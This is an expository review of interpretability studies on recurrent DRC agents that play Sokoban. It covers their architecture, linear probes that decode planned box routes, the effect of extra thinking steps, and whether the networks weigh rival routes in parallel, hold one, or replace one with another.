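# Competing candidate box routes in recurrent Sokoban-playing agents

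## Sokoban, the 2019 agent and the question of rival box routes

A Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) agent is a neural network that learns to play grid-based puzzle games by trial and error. Researchers at the AI company DeepMind introduced the design in 2019. Most later work on it concerns Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse until each one is on a marked square, called a target. The network has no built-in planning procedure, but its activations encode, often dozens of moves ahead, which squares it will push a box over and in which direction. A sequence of these squares and directions that ends at a target is called a box route.

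How the network arrives at a route is less clear. It might keep several possible routes for a box active at once and suppress all but one. It might settle on a single route early and only lengthen it, or hold one route at a time and replace it if it turns out to be blocked. These are different algorithms, but much of the literature blurs the difference with the words it uses, especially "parallel".

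### The game

A Sokoban level consists of walls, floor, boxes and as many targets as boxes. The levels in the DRC work have four boxes and four targets in an 8×8 playable area. On each move, the player goes one square up, down, left or right. If a box is on that square, the player pushes it one square in the same direction, provided the square beyond is free. If a wall or another box is in the way, nothing moves. The player cannot pull boxes. Any box may go on any target, and the level ends when every target has a box.

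Because the player cannot pull boxes, many mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there. A box against the outer wall can slide along that wall but never leave it, so if no free target lies along the wall, the level is lost, though play can continue for another hundred moves. Pushing a box onto the nearest target may also use up the only target that another box could have reached. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the board.

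To push a box right, the player must stand on its left. A route with a turn therefore needs enough floor for the player to walk round the box. A route that looks open may be impossible because the player cannot get behind the box.

### The DRC network

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* whether a network could learn to behave like a planner without built-in planning machinery. Their agent, the DRC, is "model-free", meaning that it has no simulator of the game, hand-written or learned, in which to try out moves. It uses only standard network components, whereas other networks of the time copied the structure of a search tree or another planning method into their architecture.

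The board first passes through an encoder, a few convolutional layers that turn the picture into a stack of 32 maps. Each map has the shape of the board and holds one number per square. The maps then go to three recurrent layers, stacked one on top of the other. Each is a ConvLSTM. An ordinary LSTM is a network with a memory, the cell state, and with gates that control how much of the memory to keep, how much to write into it and how much to pass on. In a ConvLSTM the memory is itself a stack of maps in the shape of the board, and the same small set of weights updates it at every square, using the activations on that square and its eight neighbours. For layer $d$ at tick $n$ the update is

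$$c_d^n = f \odot c_d^{n-1} + i \odot \tanh\left(W_1 * e + W_2 * h_{d-1}^n + W_3 * h_d^{n-1} + b\right), \qquad h_d^n = o \odot \tanh(c_d^n).$$

Here $c$ is the cell state, $h$ is the layer's output (the "hidden state") and $e$ is the encoded board. The term $h_{d-1}^n$ is the output of the layer below, except in the bottom layer, which receives the top layer's output from the previous tick. The star is convolution with a 3×3 kernel, $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication and $b$ is a learned constant. At every update, further convolutions over the same three inputs recompute the forget gate $f$, the input gate $i$ and the output gate $o$, which are also maps.

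One pass through the whole stack is a tick. One move in the game is a step. The label DRC($D$,$N$) gives the number of layers and the number of ticks per step, so DRC(3,3), the version in nearly all later work, runs its three layers three times before each move:

$$s_t = g(g(g(s_{t-1}, e_t), e_t), e_t),$$

where $s$ collects all the cell states and outputs and $g$ is one tick. All three ticks use the same weights and the same picture of the board. The state at the end of a step is the starting state of the next, so whatever the network has worked out by then carries over. After the third tick a small fully connected network reads the top layer's maps and produces a probability for each move, along with an estimate of the reward to come.

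The network's maps preserve location. Apart from small fixed shifts in particular maps, the numbers at row 3, column 5 belong to the square at row 3, column 5 of the board, so the maps can hold a route as a trail of active squares. Information about a particular square spreads slowly, however. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) points out that a 3×3 kernel moves information by one square per convolution. Three layers run for three ticks each step, which makes nine successive updates, so this information can travel at most nine squares per step. (A shortcut feeds the mean and maximum of every map back to all squares at once, but these values don't include positions.) Trails grow more slowly than this in practice. On a 20×20 level, the same researchers saw them reach seven to ten squares from the box and the target within the first four steps.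 A long route therefore cannot appear all at once, so it makes sense to ask what happens at each tick.

The 2019 agent learned from reward alone, with no example solutions, no task of predicting the next board, and no bonus for anything resembling a route. It received 10 for completing a level, 1 for getting a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and −0.01 for every step. IMPALA, the actor-critic algorithm used for training, makes a move more likely when the reward that followed it exceeded the network's own estimate, and less likely when the reward fell short.

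The levels came from a computer-generated collection of 900,000 that DeepMind released as Boxoban. The release also includes medium and hard sets, which Guez and colleagues made by keeping only levels that a trained DRC network had failed to solve in ten attempts. After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of unseen levels from the ordinary, "unfiltered" set, compared with 96% for the best network without recurrence and 74% for an LSTM with the same depth and number of ticks but a flat memory instead of maps.

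### Two trained agents

Much of the later evidence comes from linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the activations of an already trained network. For each possible answer, it computes a weighted sum of the activations using a separate set of learned weights, then picks the answer with the highest sum. If a probe can tell from the activations at one square which way a box will next leave that square, then the network holds that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

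Nobody has run these probes on DeepMind's original network. Two later groups trained their own DRC(3,3) agents. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained theirs for 250 million transitions (moves in the game). Its input is an 8×8 board with each square encoded as one of seven types, such as wall, floor, box or target. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained theirs about eight times as long. Its input is a 10×10 image with one coloured pixel per square. The outer ring is always wall, so the playable area is also 8×8.

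| | Bush and colleagues | Garriga-Alonso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Board as the network receives it | 8×8 squares, symbolic | 10×10 pixels |
| Length of training | 250 million transitions | 2.003 billion steps |
| Cost of each step | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Standing still | one of the available moves | not available |
| Unseen unfiltered levels solved | 97.3% | 99.3% |

The longer-trained agent has 1.29 million parameters, while the 2019 paper reports about two million for what should be the same architecture. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues confirmed privately with the original researchers that some of the published counts were typographical errors. Taufeeque and colleagues later analyzed the longer-trained agent's network weight by weight.

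These differences may be part of the reason when results from the two agents seem to clash. A time penalty ten times as large could well favour a network that commits sooner, and eight times as much training could sharpen or remove habits that a less trained network still has. No experiment has isolated either effect on box routes. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is an author on both projects.

### Extra time to think

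Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach to planning. They looked for things a planner should be able to do, such as making good use of extra time, rather than examining the networks' inner workings. To test this, they made trained networks take up to ten "thinking steps" at the start of each level. During a thinking step, the agent's chosen move has no effect on the board, but the recurrent layers keep running, which gives DRC(3,3) three more ticks per step. The DRC networks gained about five percentage points on medium levels. A simpler LSTM without maps gained nothing, so recurrence alone does not guarantee the benefit.

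Garriga-Alonso and colleagues got firmer numbers for the effect in their replication by running their agent on 50,000 medium levels with 0 to 16 thinking steps. It solved 76.6% of the levels with no thinking steps and 81.3% with six, a gain of 4.7 percentage points, and more than six brought no further improvement. (Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the 4.7-point gain to ten repetitions of the first observation, but the original measurement peaked at six.) The gain is a net figure, since the agent solved 6.87% of the levels only with six thinking steps and 2.23% only with none.

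In one level that the agent solves only with thinking steps, the agent without them pushes a box one square to the right and moves on to another, and by then a third box can no longer reach its target. With thinking steps, it starts with a different box and solves the level. On average across such levels, the first three boxes reach targets later with thinking steps than without, and the fourth reaches its target sooner, which is consistent with the agent starting too hastily when it has no extra time.

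The agent also seems to make its own thinking time. It cannot stand still, but early in a level it often walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step lowers its reward. Giving it six thinking steps at the start eliminates about 75% of these early circles. When Garriga-Alonso and colleagues replaced a circle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent then made exactly the same moves for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. The circles evidently helped mainly by giving the agent more time to compute.

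So the network makes good use of extra computation before it acts, and the box routes that probes decode from it grow longer and more accurate during that time. Whether it compares routes during these extra ticks is a separate question, which requires first defining what counts as comparing routes.

### What makes two routes rivals

Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which one box has two equally good ways to its target, down and then right, or right and then down. A stripped-down version fits on a floor four squares by four, with walls all round. P is the player, B the box, T the target and # a wall:

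```
     1  2  3  4
1    P  .  .  .
2    .  B  .  .
3    .  .  #  .
4    .  .  .  T
```

The box starts at row 2, column 2. The player can step right to the square above the box, push it down twice, walk round to its left side and push it right twice. Or the player can step down to the square left of the box, push it right twice, walk round to the top and push it down twice. Either way takes seven moves, four of them pushes. The wall in the middle rules out zigzags, so these are the only two routes of that length. They share only the squares where the box starts and ends, and the first push is down on one route and right on the other.

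Two routes are rivals if the agent cannot carry out both. For example, down-then-right and right-then-down are rivals when they take the same box to the same place. Routes for two boxes are rivals if both end on the same target, since only one box can stay there. Bush and colleagues show several levels in which the decoded plan at first sends two boxes to one target and some ticks later redirects one of them.

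If a larger board also has a second box and a second target in a far corner, the network may lengthen the trails for both boxes by one square in a single tick. The two routes are compatible, so the agent will carry out both and nothing needs pruning. Bush and colleagues call this "parallel planning", and in their examples the agent extends routes to two different targets within one tick. They correctly note that standard planning algorithms instead expand one node at a time. A convolutional network can extend both routes at once because it applies the same weights to every square simultaneously. These examples don't show whether any one box ever has two routes.

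The ambiguity remains in recent work. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) lists planning features for agents of this kind, including "Multiple partial plans can be extended in parallel." That description would fit both an agent planning one route for each of four boxes and an agent planning four alternative routes for a single box.

Compatible routes can also be mistaken for rivals when two boxes cross the same square at different times. Suppose the agent is going to push one box right across a square at move 5 and another box down across it at move 20. The network may then represent both "right" and "down" for that square, and a snapshot of its activations could look just like the conflict on the small board, even though both pushes will happen. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network keeps the later push in separate maps until the earlier one is done. Two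 directions at one square are therefore poor evidence of competition unless they are also followed over time, to see whether one fades without its push ever happening or remains until the push is made.

### Three accounts and what they predict

On the *parallel-candidates account*, rival routes are active at the same time and the network then suppresses all but one. On the small board, "down" and "right" should both be active at the box's square in the early ticks, at comparable strength, and both routes should start to lengthen. Then one should strengthen while the other fades, either square by square or all at once. On this account, the winning route causes the losing one to fade, so both should remain if the "down" and "right" activations were prevented from influencing each other.

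On the *single-route account*, the network chooses one route early and afterwards only extends it. The first detectable signal on the box's square should therefore indicate only one direction. The route should grow from there until it reaches the target, while the signal for the other route never rises above the background. The network would have chosen before any part of the route appeared, presumably as the encoder and first convolutions processed the layout.

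The *replacement account* also has one route at a time, but allows the network to drop it. No route fails on the small board, so this account predicts the same sequence as the single-route account, from one direction to one arm to the target. Adding a wall at row 4, column 3 can distinguish the two accounts, because it closes the down-then-right route just before the target. A player who pushes the box down twice then loses it for good, since the box cannot leave the bottom row and has nowhere to go along it. Suppose the network's activations begin with the downward arm.

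| Account | Small board, early ticks | Small board, later ticks | With the lower arm closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel-candidates | both directions active on the box's square | one rises, the other falls | the right-hand arm is already active while the lower one fades |
| Single-route | one direction active | the same arm reaches the target | the lower arm runs up to the wall and stays; no other arm appears |
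| Replacement | one direction active | the same arm reaches the target | the lower arm fades, and only then does the right-hand arm appear |

On the altered board, the agent abandons one route and ends with the correct one, whether it considers candidate routes in parallel or replaces one with another. Pictures of the plan before and after would be identical under both accounts. The accounts differ in the order of events in between, and in whether the second route was present before the first one failed.

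Reading off that order takes some care. The network has three layers, and if one shows "down" while another shows "right", it is debatable whether the network holds two routes or is halfway through changing from one to the other. Activations also vary in strength, so researchers have to decide how weak a trail can be and still count as a route. Trails in this network grow both forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. On the small board, two stubs might reach back from the target, one left along the bottom row and one up the right-hand column, well before either connects with the box. These stubs are the beginnings of rival routes, but whether they already count as rival candidates depends on how complete a route has to be.

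The gain from thinking steps is compatible with all three accounts. If routes compete, more ticks let the competition finish before the first irreversible push. If each box has only one route, more ticks let that route reach its target and let the other boxes' routes catch up, so the agent no longer starts moving with only a quarter of its plan ready. If routes replace one another, more ticks give a bad route time to run into its obstacle and a better one time to replace it. All three accounts fit the later placement of the first boxes equally well. They also fit the levels that the agent loses by thinking longer, because the extra ticks can change which box it goes for first, sometimes for the worse.

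Garriga-Alonso and colleagues also solved their levels with A*, a standard search algorithm, which gave them two measures of each level's difficulty: the length of the shortest solution and the number of positions A* examined before finding it. Levels that needed more thinking steps had clearly longer solutions, but thinking time was only weakly related to the number of positions examined. This is shaky evidence for the single-route account, on which thinking time should depend on the length of the route and not on the number of alternatives. The number of positions A* examines depends on the rule of thumb it uses to choose where to look first, and Garriga-Alonso and colleagues explain the weak relation by suggesting that the network may well use a different one.

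Both accounts could also be true, on different boards. A network could hold two routes for a few ticks when they are evenly matched, as on the small board, and consider routes one at a time when the first looks much better than the rest and then fails. Observing either pattern on one board would not show what happens on another.

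## The first probes for box routes and what they can show

To choose between these accounts, researchers need to read a route from the activations while the network is still working it out. Bush and colleagues devised a linear probe for this, which predicts the direction in which the agent will next push a box off a given square. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) used this design for the longer-trained agent in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, before Bush and colleagues published their own paper. Both probes predict the route that the agent will take well, but they are much less reliable for finding a route that the agent considers and then drops, because their training labels record only what the agent did.

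### Labels from the agent's later moves

The researchers record the trained agent's activations at every step as it plays. After each episode, they label every square for each step with the direction in which the agent next pushed a box off that square (up, down, left or right), or "never" if no such push followed.

Take the four-by-four board with two equally good routes, and suppose the agent pushes the box down and then right. These are the labels at the start, with a dot for "never":

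```
     1  2  3  4
1    .  .  .  .
2    .  ↓  .  .
3    .  ↓  .  .
4    .  →  →  .
```

The target at row 4, column 4 gets "never" because the box stays there. The three squares that only the other route would have used, at row 2, columns 3 and 4, and row 3, column 4, also get "never". After the first push, the box's starting square changes to "never".

An agent that preferred the other route would produce different labels on the same board, so Bush and colleagues trained new probes for every saved version of the agent when they studied how plans emerged during training.

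The labels mark where the agent will push boxes but not when. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores the timing of its moves. They trained probes with 10,240 weights, which read a whole layer at once, to predict the agent's move up to ten steps ahead. These did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board. The plan therefore seems to be a map of the board rather than a list of moves, and a map can hold two rival routes wherever they use different squares.

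### From activations to arrows

Bush and colleagues' main probe is "1×1", meaning that it reads one square at a time. It takes the 32 numbers that one layer's cell state holds at that square after the last of the three ticks. Call this list of numbers $g$. The probe has a list of 32 weights, $w_k$, for each label $k$, which makes 160 weights in all, and it computes a score for each label:

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}.$$

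The second formula turns the five scores into probabilities. Training by logistic regression adjusts the weights to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The probe uses the same 160 weights for every square of the board.

To draw a picture, the researchers keep only the highest-scoring label for each square. They draw an arrow if the label is a direction and leave the square blank if it is "never". They treat the arrows across the whole board as the agent's plan at that moment and use these pictures to watch plans form. Adding one of the lists $w_k$ to the activations at a square can also steer the agent.

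The training data came from 3,000 episodes on unfiltered levels, which gave 106,600 transitions and so about 6.8 million labelled squares. Another 1,000 episodes were used for testing. Bush and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the three layers five times, with different starting weights each time. The scores hardly varied between repeats.

They also trained baseline probes on the raw board, with the type of the square as the only input. A probe can score well because of something the network has computed, or because the answer is easy to guess from the board. The baseline measures how well a probe of the same kind can guess without the network.

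### How accurate the arrows are

Plain accuracy would be misleading here. Judging by the published precision and recall figures, roughly nine squares in ten carry the label "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would be right about 90% of the time without finding a single route. Bush and colleagues use F1 scores instead. For the label "down", precision is the share of the probe's "down" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of true "down" squares that the probe finds. F1 combines the two:

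$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A label's F1 score is high only if its precision and recall are both high. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the five labels, so a rare label such as "up" counts as much as "never". A probe that always answers "never" scores about 0.95 on that label and zero on the other four, so its macro F1 is 0.19.

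The 1×1 probes of Bush and colleagues got these F1 scores on the test episodes:

| Label | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.963 |
| Up | 0.803 | 0.913 | 0.881 | 0 |
| Down | 0.839 | 0.926 | 0.859 | 0 |
| Left | 0.895 | 0.925 | 0.806 | 0 |
| Right | 0.811 | 0.916 | 0.832 | 0.308 |
| Average (macro F1) | 0.868 | 0.935 | 0.874 | 0.254 |

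The baseline has to predict the same thing for every square of the same type. It predicts "right" for some squares, presumably those with a box that is not yet on a target, and "never" for all others. The trained network's activations contain far more information than that. Even so, the best probe, on layer 2, misses the push or gets its direction wrong for about 8% of the squares from which the agent later pushes a box, so a single missing arrow is weak evidence that the agent won't push a box from that square.

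Bush and colleagues also trained 3×3 probes, which read a square together with its eight neighbours. This doubled the baseline's macro F1 to 0.52 but raised the layer 2 score only from 0.93 to 0.95, so most of what the network represents about a push is evidently stored at the square itself. The scores for layers 1 and 3 rose more, by about 0.07 each, possibly because some of the maps in those layers are offset from the board by a square or so, as Taufeeque and colleagues later found in the longer-trained agent. A 1×1 probe would then read the wrong square for part of the information.

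Some of the remaining errors may be accurate readings of routes the agent considers before settling on its final plan. Bush and colleagues noticed that later steps almost always correct the mistakes in a decoded plan, and they suspect that many of these mistakes are such routes. If they are right, F1 penalizes a probe for detecting them, and a probe that showed every route under consideration would score lower than one that showed only the final route.

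### The 2024 version and its missing five steps

For the longer-trained agent, Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe with more inputs. At each square, it takes the cell state and the output of all three layers, 192 numbers in total. They trained it on the hard levels with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero, then tested it on 1,000 medium levels, where its F1 was 86.4 out of 100. A much sparser probe, with 63 non-zero weights, still reached 73.1.

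The 86.4 score is not comparable with the macro F1 scores above. Taufeeque and colleagues used a different agent and harder test levels, and they pooled all the labels before computing a single F1. If they counted "never" in the same way as the directions, the result would equal accuracy, and a probe that always predicted "never" would probably score above 86.4. Presumably the published score gives that label less weight or none.

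How far ahead the arrows reach is easier to interpret. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a network without memory for comparison, and a box-direction probe on it predicted moves with 80% accuracy 50 steps before they happened. Even that network evidently computes much of a long route from a single observation of the board. But this accuracy is measured only on moves that happened. Arrows on routes the agent dropped don't affect it, so the figure would be the same even if the network held several alternatives at that point.

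Taufeeque and colleagues left the first five steps of every episode out of the probe's training data "because the plan is still forming". This makes sense for a probe meant to read finished plans. The labels come from the end of the episode, so in those early steps the activations may still represent a different route from the one in the label, and training on such examples would add noise to the probe's weights.

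The early steps excluded from the probe's training are, however, the most interesting ones for studying rival routes. Some of the same researchers later examined a two-route board without a probe. Both directions were about equally active on the box's square during the first step, and one had become dominant by the end of the second, so the whole competition on that board fell within the excluded period. The finished probe can still be run on early steps, but it was trained on states in which a competition this short would already be over.

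Bush and colleagues describe no such exclusion. But they trained their probes only on the state after each step's last tick, and their training episodes averaged about 36 steps. If their agent chooses between competing routes equally fast, only one training snapshot per episode would come from before the choice.

### Two routes through a probe with one answer per square

Suppose that on the small board the network really does hold both routes at full strength for a tick. Apart from the box's starting square, every square that needs an arrow belongs to only one route, so the probe can mark both branches. At the starting square it has to choose. If "down" scores slightly higher than "right" there, the picture is:

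```
     1  2  3  4
1    .  .  .  .
2    .  ↓  →  ↓
3    .  ↓  .  ↓
4    .  →  →  .
```

This looks like one complete route and a stray piece that starts beside the box without being attached to it. A reader could easily take the piece for an error, or for a trail growing back from the target. Automatic measures can miss it too. Taufeeque and colleagues measured the quality of a plan partly by adding up the lengths of unbroken chains of arrows that start at a box. On this board that would count the four arrows of down-then-right and none of the other three. (They also counted all squares with an arrow, attached or not, and that count would include them.)

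That picture assumes that both routes are as strong as a route the agent is about to carry out. A weaker rival would probably leave no arrows at all, because of how logistic regression learns. For each training square, the change to the weights for label $k$ is proportional to

$$(y_k - p_k)\,g,$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the others. Say the agent went down and then right, but the square to the right of the box had some "right" activity before the agent began to push. The recorded label for that square is "never". The update therefore moves the weights for "right" away from this pattern of activity and the weights for "never" towards it.

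In other examples, weak activity grows into a route that the agent follows, which pushes the probe's weights the opposite way. The weights end up reflecting how often each outcome occurred. If a faint "right" signal led to an actual push in 30% of cases and came to nothing in 70%, a well-fitted probe gives "right" a probability of about 0.3 and "never" about 0.7, and the square stays blank. That is a correct forecast of the outcome, but it is wrong as a report on whether the network has a "right" signal at that square.

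Taufeeque and colleagues met the same difficulty in their weight-level analysis when they tried to predict the activity of the network's individual maps from the agent's actual future moves and the contents of each square. For the box-movement maps, predicted and actual activity had a correlation of 66%. They treat this as a lower bound, partly because a fit to the moves the agent made cannot account for "rejected alternative plans". They also found that the earlier probes gave weight to maps that merely tend to be active at the same time as a route, so even a correct arrow may depend partly on side effects.

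The single label also doesn't distinguish a rival push from one that is planned for later. When two boxes will cross the same square at different times, the label records only the earlier push until it is over, so the probe is trained to ignore a signal for the later push, even though that push is part of the final plan.

### What a missing second route proves

If the probe shows arrows along only one branch, that is fair evidence against two full-strength routes at that tick in the layer it reads. The probe applies the same weights to every square, so a second route encoded in the same way and as strongly as the routes the agent carries out would get arrows too. To miss such a route on the small board, the probe would have to miss three arrows in a row, which is less likely to happen by chance than missing one, though errors on neighbouring squares may well occur together.

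A probe that shows only one route is poor evidence against a weaker second route. The second route could be active at half strength, cover only a short stretch beside the box, or be stored in a form that the probe's training examples didn't teach it to use. It might also be in another layer. Bush and colleagues' separate probes can reveal that two layers disagree, while a probe that joins all three layers gives one answer for all of them. The parallel-candidates account requires only that rival routes be active at the same time at some point before one wins, and these probes are worst at detecting such overlap when it is brief and uneven.

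Arrows on both branches at the same tick would be more informative, because the rival route must have been strong enough to overcome the bias towards "never". In the longer-trained agent, the probe does mark routes that the agent doesn't follow. In one level, it marks a route down and right for the fourth box before the agent pushes the box another way. But the published picture combines the arrows from all steps of the episode, with more frequent arrows drawn darker, so it cannot show whether the two routes were ever marked at the same tick.

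In one comparison, Bush and colleagues merged the four directions into a single label, "again", so that the probe only had to predict whether the agent would push a box off the square at all. Scores rose only slightly. One explanation they offer for the rise is that the agent sometimes represents that it will use a square without having decided what to do there. The small gain suggests that such indecision is rare over a whole episode, but a contest that lasts two steps out of 36 would hardly affect the average.

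Much of what the arrows hide is still present in the five scores behind them. Here are two invented sets of scores for the box's starting square, with the probabilities they imply:

| Label | Rival present: score | Probability | No rival: score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 2.0 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Right | 1.8 | 0.40 | −3.0 | 0.01 |
| Never | 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| Up | −3.0 | 0.003 | −3.0 | 0.01 |
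| Left | −3.0 | 0.003 | −3.0 | 0.01 |

Both give the same arrow, "down". If the scores were plotted tick by tick, "right" would start level with "down" and then fall behind in one case, and stay low throughout in the other. The parallel-candidates account predicts the first pattern for this square, and the single-route account predicts the second. The gap between the two directions, $l_{\text{right}} - l_{\text{down}} = (w_{\text{right}} - w_{\text{down}}) \cdot g$, doesn't involve the weights for "never", so it avoids part of the bias. On the branches, where the competing answer is "never", a researcher would need a reference level, such as the usual "right" score on squares from which no box can go right.

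Raw scores would not fully solve the problem, because they come from the same weights, which were trained on labels that count every rejected route as a mistake. If the network marks rejected routes with activity that never predicts a push, the probe may give that activity no weight, so it won't appear in any of the five scores. Reading the network's individual channels directly avoids this problem because it needs no labels or trained probe.

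## Routes watched as they form, April 2025

Bush and colleagues also ran their probe repeatedly during the first steps of an episode, producing a series of snapshots of the developing plan. Their April 2025 article contains about fifty such series. When two boxes head for the same target, the rival routes appear in the same snapshot. If a single box changes its route, the snapshots show one route and then another, and it is harder to tell whether the two are ever present at the same time.

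Half of the series illustrate five kinds of plan formation, with five examples of each:

| Name | What the arrows do | Rival routes? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | a route lengthens from a box | none |
| Backward | a route lengthens from a target towards a box | none |
| Parallel | routes for different boxes or targets lengthen together | none |
| Evaluative | a short route for a box gives way to a longer one | one after the other |
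| Adaptive | two boxes have routes to one target, then one box gets a different target | at the same time |

The pictures show what can happen in this network, but not how often. The researchers built all the levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, and picked the examples to illustrate each kind. They did not count how often rival routes coexist on ordinary levels.

Each series also shows only one of the network's three layers. For each kind, two of the five examples show every tick of the first two steps. The other three show only the end of each of the first six steps, so their pictures are three ticks apart. An overlap that lasted a tick or two could easily fall between them.

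### Growth from boxes and targets

In the simplest series, a route only gets longer. In one level, arrows start at a box in the bottom right and advance until they join a trail extending back from the top-right target. In another, a trail extends back from the lower-right target and reaches a box by the fifth tick.

To grow a route backwards, the network first marks the square from which a box would enter the target, then the square before that, and so on. It can do this before the trail is connected to any box. Here is an idealized example with a box on square 1 and a target on square 6:

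```
Square     1  2  3  4  5  6
Tick 1     →  .  .  .  →  T
Tick 2     →  →  .  →  →  T
Tick 3     →  →  →  →  →  T
```

At this pace, the route would take five ticks to form if it grew only from the box. Taufeeque and colleagues later traced both directions of growth to particular weights in the longer-trained agent.

Bush and colleagues compare the process to bidirectional search, a standard method that searches forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. The method is efficient because it examines fewer positions. If each position allows $b$ continuations and the solution is $d$ pushes long, a forward search may have to examine about $b^d$ positions, while two searches of half the length examine about $2b^{d/2}$. With $b = 3$ and $d = 10$, that is 59,049 positions against 486.

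Working from both ends may instead save the network time. Even when each end has only one trail, and there are no alternative routes to save work on, the two trails meet in about half the time that a single trail would take. This would help even a network that never represented a second route, so growth from both ends fits all three accounts.

The parallel examples don't help decide between the accounts either, because the routes in them are compatible. In one, the routes to the two topmost targets both get longer during the third tick. In the slides for a conference talk, Bush and colleagues say that the agent constructs "sub-plans in parallel", which is clearer than "parallel planning".

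### A short route that cannot work

The evaluative examples are more relevant to the question because they show two routes for the same box. The first route looks attractive, but the player could not make all the pushes it requires. The arrows for this route then disappear, and a longer route replaces it.

In one level, the arrows at the first tick lead a box in the upper left down into a corridor and then right, to a target near the centre. The box would block the corridor, so the player could not get to the left of it to push it right, or reach another box and target in the lower left. Over the next ticks, the network replaces this route with a longer one that avoids the corridor.

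A smaller board contains the same kind of trap, with walls all round and P, B, T and # as before:

```
     1  2  3  4  5
1    P  .  .  .  .
2    .  B  .  .  .
3    #  .  #  .  .
4    .  .  T  .  .
```

The short route is two pushes down and one right. It fails because the player cannot reach row 4, column 1, to make the last push when the box is at row 4, column 2. The route that works is two pushes right, two down and one left. A plan that developed as in the example would begin with the three-push route and end with the five-push one.

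The single-route account cannot explain this because it only allows a route to grow. The replacement account fits well. The parallel-candidates account remains possible if the agent already represented the longer route, more weakly, while the short one was still there. Bush and colleagues don't mention any arrows on the longer route at that stage, but their probe would probably show no arrows for a weakly represented route.

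In another example, the shortest route appears after the first tick and is already disappearing at the second, so the network can evidently drop a route for a box in less than one step. Any overlap between the old and new routes could be just as brief, which makes the three examples with only one picture per step particularly weak evidence about whether the routes overlap.

Bush and colleagues write that the agent "appears to realize" that its route is infeasible, and take this as a sign that it evaluates its plans. A simpler process could produce the same pictures. After one tick, the activations at a square depend mostly on nearby parts of the board, and a short route to a nearby target is a reasonable guess. Later ticks bring in information from farther away, such as where the player can walk, and this may overwrite the guess. The network would then correct its plan without working out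 the consequences of a complete route or comparing it with another.

A route can also disappear without a rival. The same researchers left the player out of some levels. The network still marked routes from boxes to targets, but on some of these boards the entire plan faded after many steps and nothing replaced it. The researchers have no explanation for this. A vanished route is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a competing route suppressed it.

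The best hint that the agent holds two routes for one box at once comes from comparing layers. Bush and colleagues noticed that some mistakes appear briefly in one layer of an otherwise correct plan, and they suggest that the agent may be considering variations on its plan. If so, the main route and a variation could be active together in different layers. However, most of the mistakes they saw concern the player's own path, and they don't say how many of the brief ones affect a box route.

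### Two boxes sent to one target

In the adaptive examples, two boxes have rival routes to the same target, and both routes are visible at once.

In one level, a box in the lower left and a box in the upper left both have routes to the leftmost target during the first three ticks. The upper-left box cannot reach any other target. Over the fourth and fifth ticks, the lower-left box gets a route to one of the top targets, and the upper-left box keeps its route to the leftmost target. The timing is almost the same in a second level, where two boxes have routes to the lower-right target after the third tick, and at the fourth the network redirects the one that can reach another target.

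These two routes are rivals, and both are strong enough for the probe to mark them despite its bias towards "never". So the parallel-candidates account is partly correct for boxes that compete for a target, since rival routes are active together and then one disappears. The pictures don't show that the winning route suppresses the losing one.

If the two routes enter the target from different sides, they may share only the target square, which no box is due to leave. Competition between two directions on one square could not then decide which route the agent chooses. Information about one route would have to reach the other another way, perhaps through the activations at the target.

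Two different processes could produce these pictures. The network might plan for each box separately and repair any clash afterwards, so that each box has one route at a time and the overlap is a by-product. Or it might form several ways of matching boxes to targets and compare them. The outcome is sensible in both levels, because the box with only one possible target keeps it. If this happened reliably, it would be good evidence that the network compares matchings, but Bush and colleagues chose examples in which the repair succeeded.

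In both levels, the change starts at the fourth tick, the first after the agent's opening move, so the agent makes that move while its plan still contains the clash. At that tick the agent also sees a new picture of the board, which might help to resolve the clash, though two examples are too few to tell.

In another example, a box in the lower left has a route towards the lower-right targets for the first two steps, but this route conflicts with the plan for another box. The network then connects the box to a trail it has built from the top-left target. The description suggests that this trail existed before the box lost its first route. If so, the box had two competing candidates while the first route was still in place, but only if an unattached trail counts as a candidate.

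The network doesn't always resolve such conflicts. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found a level where the longer-trained agent tries to put two boxes on the same target, indefinitely pushing one off and replacing it with the other. They say this is rare and compare it to Sussman's anomaly, a classic problem in which a planner that handles one goal at a time undoes one while achieving another. A network that reliably compared complete assignments of boxes to targets should not get stuck this way.

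### Walls that appear and disappear

Bush and colleagues also changed the board during an episode, which never happens in training. In five levels, they added a wall after the first step to block the route that the agent was planning for a box. In all five, the network formed a new route over the following steps. In one level, the box's planned route to its target changed from straight down to left, down and then right.

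These levels again rule out the strict single-route account, and this time the reason for the change is known. They are also a fair test of whether a second route was ready in advance, because a route at anything like full strength should show some arrows in the picture taken just before the new wall. The descriptions mention no such arrows, and according to them the new route forms afterwards, which favours replacement. As before, the probe could have missed a weaker second route.

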